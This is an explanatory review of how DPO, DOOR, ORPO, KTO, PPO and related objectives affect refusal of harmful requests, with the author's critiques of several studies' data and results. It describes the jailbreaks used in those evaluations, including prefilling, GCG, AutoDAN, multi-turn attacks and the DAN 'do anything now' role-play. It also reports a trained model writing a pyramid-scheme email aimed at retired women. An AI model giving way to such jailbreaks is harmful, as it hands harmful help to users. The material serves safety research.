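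### A score for similar answers

Full answers have many tokens, so Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure for them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h^{l}_{k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h^{w}_{k}\Big\|^{2}$$

Here h^w_k is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token k of the preferred answer y_w, and h^l_k is the corresponding embedding for the rejected answer y_l. Angle brackets denote a dot product, and double bars denote a vector's length. If S_w and S_l are the sums of these embeddings for the two answers, the score is S_w · (S_l − S_w). It is high when the rejected answer's sum points in the same direction as the preferred answer's and is at least as long.

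The CHES score comes from an analysis of how fast the preferred answer's log-probability changes during training. To simplify the mathematics, Razin and colleagues treated the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, and they considered only very small steps. The resulting expression contains the dot product of every embedding in one answer with every embedding in the other, and each dot product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to 1. CHES is therefore an approximation, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what happens in training.

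The CHES score accurately predicted how much training would lower the probability of preferred answers, an effect called displacement. For each of three models, researchers ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, by CHES score and trained the model on separate groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone.

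The score partly measures length, which is a weakness. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between the embeddings of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B was two hair-braiding tutorials, with 268 tokens in the preferred answer and 564 in the rejected one. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that uses averages instead of sums.

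### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

That experiment started with two instruct models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from a 450-prompt version of SORRY-Bench, with about 370 used for training. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and the benchmark's judge labelled each answer a refusal or a non-refusal. The preferred answer was the refusal if the labels differed, or the one a reward model scored higher if they matched.

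After one pass of DPO over these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data contained no examples meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't account for the drop.

The likely cause is the make-up of the preference pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, because the models already refused so often. When one prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme, Llama's two answers were nearly identical refusals, but after DPO it wrote the email. Refusals fell both when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

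The researchers then compared several ways of preventing the drop. They tried keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which were mostly pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. They also tried adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, and using "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one answer from another model as a refusal and one as a non-refusal.

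| Training | Change in preferred answers' log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Training on the filtered data gave the better refusal rates, even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals. A drop in the log-probability of preferred answers is therefore not a reliable sign by itself that a model has become less safe, because it doesn't show which answers became more likely.

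The comparison has some confounds. The filtered run used five percent of the training set, or about 18 pairs. If its batch size was 32, like the others, it made about one weight update, compared with about twelve for the full set. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. For the runs on the models' own pairs, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is five times the rate for the runs on gold pairs and for the Olmo 3 7B instruct model. A lower rate for those runs might have reduced refusals less.

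The result applies most directly to developers who sample pairs from a model that already refuses and who keep pairs with matching labels. Discarding those pairs would remove most of the problem, but also most of the data. Razin and colleagues do not suggest that the problem always occurs, and they note that many developers have used preference losses successfully. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that ambiguous pairs can still contain useful information, but that a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it.

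### Pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer

If matched pairs cause the drop in refusals, pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance should avoid it. Two small studies in languages other than English used such pairs, and neither found a drop in refusals, though both found other problems with DPO.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on preference data in Hausa, a West African language. They translated 10,000 English examples by machine and had people correct 3,000 of them, the "gold" set. They applied SFT first and then DPO, and tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge. Every version, including the model before any Hausa training, scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts. The other scores varied:

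| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (0 to 1) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa training | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, gold data | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, gold data | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to refuse in fluent Hausa from SFT and learns when to refuse from DPO. They attribute the loss of fluency to DPO's relative objective, which rewards the model for making one answer more likely relative to the other, regardless of how well it writes.

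The perfect refusal rate is weak evidence that the models refuse harmful requests, because the judge counted any harmless answer as a refusal, including garbled text. For example, the DPO model trained on gold data produced an incoherent description of a shop when asked how to steal candles from it. A model that can barely write Hausa can't give harmful instructions in it, so this test could not have detected a loss of refusals.

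The DPO versions also score almost the same as the untrained model in every column, and in one published example all three models answer a Hausa question in Chinese. DPO may have undone what SFT taught, but the results don't rule out a technical fault that would produce the same pattern, such as failing to load the SFT weights before DPO. The study is therefore weak evidence that DPO improves judgement about when to refuse.

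Adding 7,000 machine-translated pairs helped SFT considerably but made almost no difference to DPO. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, both answers in those pairs were safe and differed only in quality. SFT could still use the preferred answers as examples of Hausa, but DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers, which was small in these pairs.

In the Brazilian-Portuguese study *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, DPO produced near-perfect training metrics but no refusals. In that attempt, the preferred answers were refusals and the rejected answers were harmful ones the model itself had written.

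Displacement can't explain this failure, because the preferred refusals became more likely. After 153 steps, their average reward, β·log(π_θ/π_ref), was +0.85. With β = 0.1, that means a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, or roughly a 5,000-fold increase in probability, but the refusals evidently remained far less likely than the compliant answers. DPO's training metrics compare two fixed texts, so they don't measure what the model writes when it chooses every token itself, which is what users see.

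The small dataset can't fully explain the failure, since a later attempt with about 28,400 ready-made pairs also failed. SFT did work. After the developers trained the model on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts, up from 1–3%. It also refused 9.2% of harmless prompts. SFT raises the probability of a refusal until the model produces it, while DPO's updates fade once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the harmful answer's.

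The preferred and rejected answers can also be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but different sources for the answers. In one version, the preferred answer always came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model being trained. The loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, but the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was between 30% and 66%. In another version, the model being trained generated several answers, and a reward model chose the best and worst of them. The ASR was then between 1% and 29%.

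Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could almost perfectly separate GPT-4o's answers from the models' own. They argue that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, which was enough to satisfy the loss, and learned little about harm. Matching the answers' lengths, removing formatting and matching their relevance to the prompt didn't fix the problem in a similar dataset, so the exact cue remains unknown. The full results don't include the models' scores before DPO, so readers can rank the datasets but can't tell whether any of them made a model less safe.

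These results seem to conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, whose damaging pairs also came from the trained model. The difference is probably due to how the pairs were selected. The best and worst of several answers are more likely to differ meaningfully in safety than two sampled answers, especially if the model doesn't already refuse nearly everything. Wang and colleagues found the lowest ASR when the two answers were moderately easy to tell apart. Pairs that were too similar gave a weak signal, while larger differences let the model rely on style.

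### The dual-objective alternative

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace DPO's weakness at teaching refusals to its gradient, the direction and size of each weight update. For one pair, the update is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where m is the margin, y_w is the refusal and y_l is the harmful answer. The first term in the brackets makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The factor σ(−m) multiplies both. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows.

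Suppose β is 0.5, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, and training lowers the harmful answer's log-probability by 10 without changing the refusal's. The margin is then 5 and σ(−m) is 0.0067, so the push towards the refusal is about 75 times weaker than at the start. Training on that pair has almost stopped, although the refusal is no more likely than before. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also find that rejected answers dominate the loss, and propose a variant that limits their influence. Zhao and colleagues also criticise DPO for not holding down answers outside the pair, which can therefore gain probability at the refusal's expense.

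Their remedy, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x\oplus y_{l,<k})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, with the opening tokens of the harmful answer, up to a randomly chosen length, added after the prompt (shown by ⊕). This trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. The push towards the refusal no longer depends on the margin, so it doesn't weaken when the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The second term, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers ρ_θ(y_l), the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, and so makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. The researchers also mixed in ordinary SFT on harmless examples to preserve the model's general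 abilities.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates the SFT term on the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under a safer model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 1/τ. The main experiments used τ = 5, so a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model gets a weight of 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a DPO-trained model as the safer one, so the method can still depend on DPO to find these tokens.

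They tested the methods against several attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. GCG and AutoDAN are programs that search for text which makes a model comply when added to a request. A multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | ASR, prefilling | ASR, GCG | ASR, AutoDAN | ASR, multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
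|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

DPO made the model safer than the original against three of the four attacks, so it still taught some refusal behavior despite the shrinking gradient. It trails DOOR most clearly against prefilling, where its attack success rate is almost four times as high. Most of DOOR's advantage there comes from SFT with harmful openings, which changes the data as much as the objective because ordinary refusal datasets lack such examples. The second term of the DOOR loss matters more against GCG and AutoDAN.

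None of the methods protected Llama much against multi-turn attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, these attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time with W-DOOR, 44.6% with DPO and 52.5% with DOOR. W-DOOR's gains came with slightly more refusals on XSTest, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure over-refusal.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

DPO is weak against prefilling because it mainly changes the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each trained model's predictions had moved from the original model's at each token position. DPO had mainly changed predictions for the first few tokens, while SFT with harmful openings had changed later positions too, and by more. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the words of a refusal even lower probability than the original model did. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also found that the divergence between a DPO model and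 its reference was high for the early tokens and then faded.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this by the way a language model continues its own text. Once an answer has begun "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training tends to carry on refusing. Because the later words of a refusal are already likely, training changes their probabilities little. In SFT, the push on the score of a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1 and a later word 0.99, the push on the first is 90 times as strong.

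The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose gradient is also a sum over tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every token after some point has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions there is at most proportional to √(2ε), for either loss. Real models meet this condition only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave later tokens much higher probabilities than the first few, but the averages levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the gradient for later tokens is still substantial, so the theory explains why training affects the first tokens more, but it doesn't imply that the rest are unaffected. The proof covers only the start of training.

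This concentration helps explain how likelihood displacement can turn a refusal into full compliance. If the opening words decide most of what follows, training only has to make the usual first words of a refusal less likely. Before DPO, Llama's answers to the pyramid-scheme request opened with "I cannot" and "I can't". After DPO, it opened with an email subject line and went on to write the rest of the email.

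## Training objectives compared on the same data

Developers can train on the same examples with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or several other objectives, including odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Two studies published in 2026 each trained a model repeatedly, aiming to change only the objective between runs. One ranked ORPO safest at large training budgets, while the other ranked it last among the preference methods. Their findings on DPO also conflict.

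### Five more objectives

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, and the rejected answers became more likely too. SFT had taught the model the general manner of the dialogues, which both kinds of answer share. Their remedy adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

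$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big],\qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here log P_θ(y|x) is the average log-probability per token of answer y, so answers are not penalised for length. The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. Hong and colleagues set λ, the weight of the preference term, to values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. ORPO needs no reference model or separate SFT stage.

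Using odds penalizes rejected answers less than using a plain ratio of probabilities would. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 0.6 and training continues until the log ratio reaches 2. The rejected answer's probability then has to fall to 0.08 with a plain ratio, but only to 0.17 with odds. Hong and colleagues chose odds because they found that a plain ratio suppresses rejected answers too strongly when the model is still learning the task.

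If the preferred answer is a refusal, ORPO's SFT term keeps raising the refusal's probability, however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. ORPO should therefore be less prone to the likelihood displacement that can make DPO reduce refusals.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each example is one answer with a label, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

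$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho_\theta(y))\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

ρ_θ(y) is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable examples, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. The reference point z_0 estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. To limit the computation, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios.

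This reference point, z_0, should discourage blanket refusal. If training makes refusals more likely after every prompt, the mismatched pairs become more likely too, z_0 rises, and the loss stops improving. KTO also avoids a weakness of DPO, whose updates towards a refusal shrink once the paired harmful answer has become unlikely. In KTO, the size of each update depends on the ρ_θ of the answer being trained on and on z_0. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxicity.

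The remaining three objectives are variations on SFT, described here as Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, used them. Conditional fine-tuning places a control token c, such as a marker for "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})$$

The model learns to associate each marker with a kind of answer, and developers then add the "safe" marker to every prompt after deployment. If the safe examples include refusals, the marker should make refusals more likely. The loss does not make unsafe answers less likely when the marker is absent.

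Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and keeps the SFT loss. The developer adds an explicit request for some undesirable behavior, such as faulty logic, to a share of the prompts, so that the model will link the behavior to the request and won't show it when nobody asks. The method is meant to stop undesirable behavior in the training data from generalizing, so it has no direct effect on refusals.

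KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a cost for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

If the starting model refuses harmful requests, the penalty should help preserve those refusals. But training computes the penalty only on the prompts in the dataset, so if they are all math problems, it protects refusals only indirectly.

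### Six objectives on harmless tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked how much safety a model loses when developers train it further on an ordinary task. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, conditional fine-tuning, inoculation prompting and KL-regularised fine-tuning on four datasets. The datasets were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the engineering questions from SuperGPQA, and sets of legal and cybersecurity questions. They used the instruct versions of five models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B.

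Each run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training stopped at a fixed budget, which ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Even the largest budget is small, at less than one token for each of the 939,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT data.

To measure safety, the researchers rewrote StrongREJECT's harmful requests using five simple jailbreaks. In four of them, they told the model to begin with "Sure, I am happy to help!", play a character called DAN that can "do anything now", write a Wikipedia article on the subject, or translate the request into Zulu and then respond. In the fifth, they told the model that it was an unrestricted assistant. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT's trained classifier.

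The paper reports that at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on the model and little on the objective. At 200,000 tokens and above, the ASR rose faster with SFT and DPO than with the other four objectives. For Llama 3.1 8B at 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

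Those two ASRs are too close to rank. Even if each covers all 313 StrongREJECT prompts under all five jailbreaks, the 0.6-point difference has a margin of error of about two points. The 13.5-point difference in accuracy is much clearer. On these figures, a developer who chose ORPO over inoculation prompting would lose a lot of mathematical ability for no demonstrated gain in safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as the practical default.

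### The averages contradict the curves

The paper also gives the mean ASR of Llama 3.1 8B over all jailbreaks and token budgets, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
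| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

On GSM8K, KL regularisation has the highest mean attack success rate (ASR), although the paper presents it as a protective objective. Plain SFT has the second lowest, and their intervals don't overlap. Inoculation prompting also has a higher mean ASR than SFT there, which conflicts with the claim that it consistently reduces vulnerability.

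This pattern is hard to explain by averaging over budgets, although averaging can hide differences that appear only late in training. If all six objectives started level and SFT then rose fastest, SFT should have one of the highest averages. The most prominent curves show only the DAN jailbreak, so SFT may have done better against the other four, but the paper also describes SFT as having the steepest rise when it averages over the jailbreaks, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

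ORPO's low average attack success rate (ASR) on GSM8K is the best evidence in its favour. Its interval does not overlap those for KL regularisation, inoculation prompting or conditional fine-tuning, and overlaps slightly with that for SFT. Yet its ASR at 800,000 tokens, 8.7%, is higher than its 6.8% average. If both figures cover the same jailbreaks, ORPO became less safe during training, at least towards the end. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ORPO halts or even reverses the growth in vulnerability.

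On the other three datasets, all six intervals overlap, and the best and worst objectives differ by at most 1.6 points. One objective is lowest on the legal and cybersecurity questions and another is lowest on SuperGPQA, which could happen by chance alone. The table therefore supports a modest claim about ORPO on one mathematics dataset, but not the paper's broader conclusion that the objective becomes a primary driver of safety as training grows.

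The training data also differed between methods. Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers as the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, so the data for these two methods contained information about safety that the data for SFT and KL-regularised fine-tuning did not. The paper doesn't describe where the unsafe answers came from. They can't fully explain ORPO's result, since DPO used them too and did no better than SFT, but they make it impossible to attribute that result to the objective alone.

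Inoculation prompting raises a similar problem. It is normally used on data that contains some bad behavior, but GSM8K's solutions are correct. Vennemeyer and colleagues altered half of the training prompts and state that the method needs no additional data, so the answers presumably stayed correct. In that case, the model was trained to ignore requests for bad behavior. This may help against jailbreaks, but it is nearly the opposite of the method's original purpose.

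The formulas in the paper also differ from the standard ones. Its DPO loss compares the log-probabilities of the two answers directly, without a reference model. If the preferred answer is already far more likely, the pair starts with a large margin instead of zero and barely changes the weights. For a mathematics problem, an instruct model probably already assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to an unsafe reply, so training with this loss may have changed it little.

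The ORPO formula replaces the odds ratio with the same difference in log-probabilities. It amounts to SFT plus a DPO-like term, a design that Hong and colleagues considered and rejected. The formula for KL regularisation has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, and the code may well follow the standard definitions throughout. If it doesn't, the results labelled DPO and ORPO come from other methods.

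### Persona drift

Vennemeyer and colleagues also looked for persona drift, a change in the character a model displays across unrelated questions. They used multiple-choice style tests for the "Dark Triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. The score for each trait is the probability that the model gives the answer a person with that trait would give.

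For Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K, the scores hardly changed at small and medium budgets. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, they rose most with SFT and less with DPO and inoculation prompting, but with ORPO and KL regularisation they were statistically indistinguishable from the original model's. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed broadly stable under most objectives. Training on the legal questions caused less drift overall.

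These tests measure something separate from refusals, so a developer couldn't use either measure as a substitute for the other. Inoculation prompting shows this most clearly. The paper credits it with better resistance to jailbreaks than SFT but finds about the same persona drift. On GSM8K, models trained with KL regularisation have a stable persona but the highest mean ASR.

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO prevents drift because its SFT term anchors the model to the task. That term can't be enough by itself, because plain SFT uses only that term and caused the most drift. The contrast with unsafe answers can't be enough either, because DPO includes it and also caused drift. Perhaps the two work only in combination, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

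The result for KL regularisation is just as hard to explain. Its penalty had a weight of 0.001, so even a divergence of 10 would add only 0.01 to the loss. With a penalty that small, training should be nearly identical to SFT, yet the two differ in both persona drift and ASR. The penalty may have been larger in practice, depending on how the code adds up the divergence over tokens. Otherwise, some of the differences between objectives may be no larger than those between two runs of the same objective. The paper doesn't report the repeated training runs needed to check this.

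### Four methods on safety data

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse situation, trying to make an unsafe model safer. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, that had been through SFT on general instructions with no safety data. They then trained it on 9,686 examples of ordinary instructions and 10,796 harmful requests, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

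The methods were DPO, KTO, ORPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. For PPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on the same preferences. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The study's false acceptance rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so it is close to an ASR without jailbreaks. Human annotators agreed with 98.4% of the judge's decisions on this measure. The table gives the rates at temperature 1. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the test used other prompts from the same dataset. The other two datasets were not used in training.

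| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

All four training methods made the model much safer on the kind of prompt it had trained on, but they differed more on unfamiliar prompts. DPO and PPO kept harmful answers below 20% on both outside datasets, while ORPO produced them about five times as often there as on PKU-SafeRLHF. The four methods ranked in the same order on the outside datasets at temperature 0.1.

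DPO succeeded here with safety pairs that each contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. This fits the earlier evidence that pairs of two refusals cause DPO-trained models to refuse less. DPO also made a mostly compliant model safer, which it failed to do in the Brazilian-Portuguese study.

The best-of-16 results help separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model gave a harmful answer 91.3% of the time. If its 16 answers to each prompt were independent, at least one would be harmless for 77% of the prompts, but the answer the reward model chose was harmless for only 26%. Either the reward model often picked a harmful answer over a harmless one, or the SFT model gave harmful answers to the same prompts every time. PPO training with the same reward model produced harmless answers 98% of the time, so a reward model that selects poorly among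 existing answers can still be good enough to train with.

Refusals of harmless prompts were mostly below 3% for every method, but those prompts were ordinary instructions and summarisation tasks. None of the test sets concentrated on harmless requests that look dangerous, as XSTest does, so DPO or PPO may still have made the model overcautious. False refusals rose steeply when Janiak and colleagues let PPO move further from its reference model, and they tuned its KL penalty to prevent that. The DPO model's answers to harmful requests more often offered alternatives or guidance, but its answers to ordinary prompts were long-winded.

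The training settings may have put KTO at a disadvantage. It used the same learning rate as DPO (1 × 10⁻⁶), but Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

A second set of runs, on Qwen2, changes the order at the top. These are the false acceptance rates at temperature 1:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 10.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |
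| DPO | 7.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 1.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

Janiak and colleagues did not include PPO in this test. Among KTO, DPO and ORPO, KTO was clearly the safest, and DPO did only slightly better than ORPO on BeaverTails. They describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two models, but DPO's lead over KTO did not hold in both, and the only ranking that did was ORPO's last place among the preference methods.

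ORPO also came last in an older comparison. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model with 11 preference losses on 47,077 pairs and judged its answers with the classifier Llama Guard 3. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 64.4% before this training to 99.3% with DPO and 98.7% with KTO, but only to 66.4% with ORPO. Against adversarial prompts, the ASR fell from 45.6% to 1.0% with DPO, 1.1% with KTO and 33.1% with ORPO. ORPO made the model less safe on requests about suicide and self-harm, where the share of safe answers fell from 84.3% to 76.7%. The training pairs again came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the study confirms ORPO's weakness on another model but not on other training data.

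### Why the studies disagree about ORPO

The two 2026 studies gave ORPO different jobs:

| | Training on harmless tasks | Training on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Instruct models that already had safety training | LLaMA-7B after SFT with no safety data |
| Preferred answers | Correct or safer answers to task questions | Better answers to instructions, safe answers to harmful requests |
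| Aim | Learn the task without losing safety | Become safer |
| Amount of training | Up to 800,000 tokens, with LoRA | Five passes over about 20,500 examples |
| Safety test | Harmful requests with jailbreaks | Harmful requests without jailbreaks |
| ORPO's preference term | Probability ratio as written, weight 0.05 | Odds ratio, weight 0.5 |
| ORPO's result | Lowest mean ASR on one of four datasets | More harmful answers than DPO, KTO or PPO on unfamiliar prompts |

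Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a model that was already fairly safe stayed so when trained with ORPO, at least on GSM8K. Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO was worse than the alternatives at making an unsafe model safe. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because an objective could preserve safety well but be bad at adding it. Janiak and colleagues' finding has more support, because it holds for two models in their study and for Falcon in the older one, and the differences are far larger than the uncertainty from the number of prompts.

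The explanations are much less well supported than the measurements. Both studies attribute ORPO's result to its SFT term, but Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the term keeps the model stable, while Janiak and colleagues suggest that it makes ORPO generalise poorly, as SFT does. Neither study tested its explanation by training a version of ORPO without the term.

The comparison with SFT in the LLaMA-7B study is also misleading. The SFT model had not been trained on any safety data, so its high rate of harmful answers can't show what imitating safe answers would achieve. SFT on safe answers helped in the experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, which is also evidence against blaming the term.

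A simpler possibility is that ORPO, at the settings these researchers used, changes a model less than the other methods do. It would then preserve a safe model's safety, but also much of an unsafe model's behavior. Several results fit this. Models trained with ORPO learned GSM8K more slowly than those trained with the other objectives at small and medium budgets, and they showed no measurable persona drift. In the LLaMA-7B study, the ORPO model's answers stayed closest in length to the starting model's, and the Falcon model's safety score barely changed.

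This too is conjecture, and it doesn't explain every result. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached much higher accuracy than ORPO with about the same ASR, so a model can learn a task well without losing much safety. The odds ratio's milder penalty could explain why ORPO changes a model less, but not in the harmless-task study if that study's code followed the printed formula. A fair test would train the same starting model with each objective until all the versions had moved equally far from it, and then compare their answers to harmful requests.

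## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

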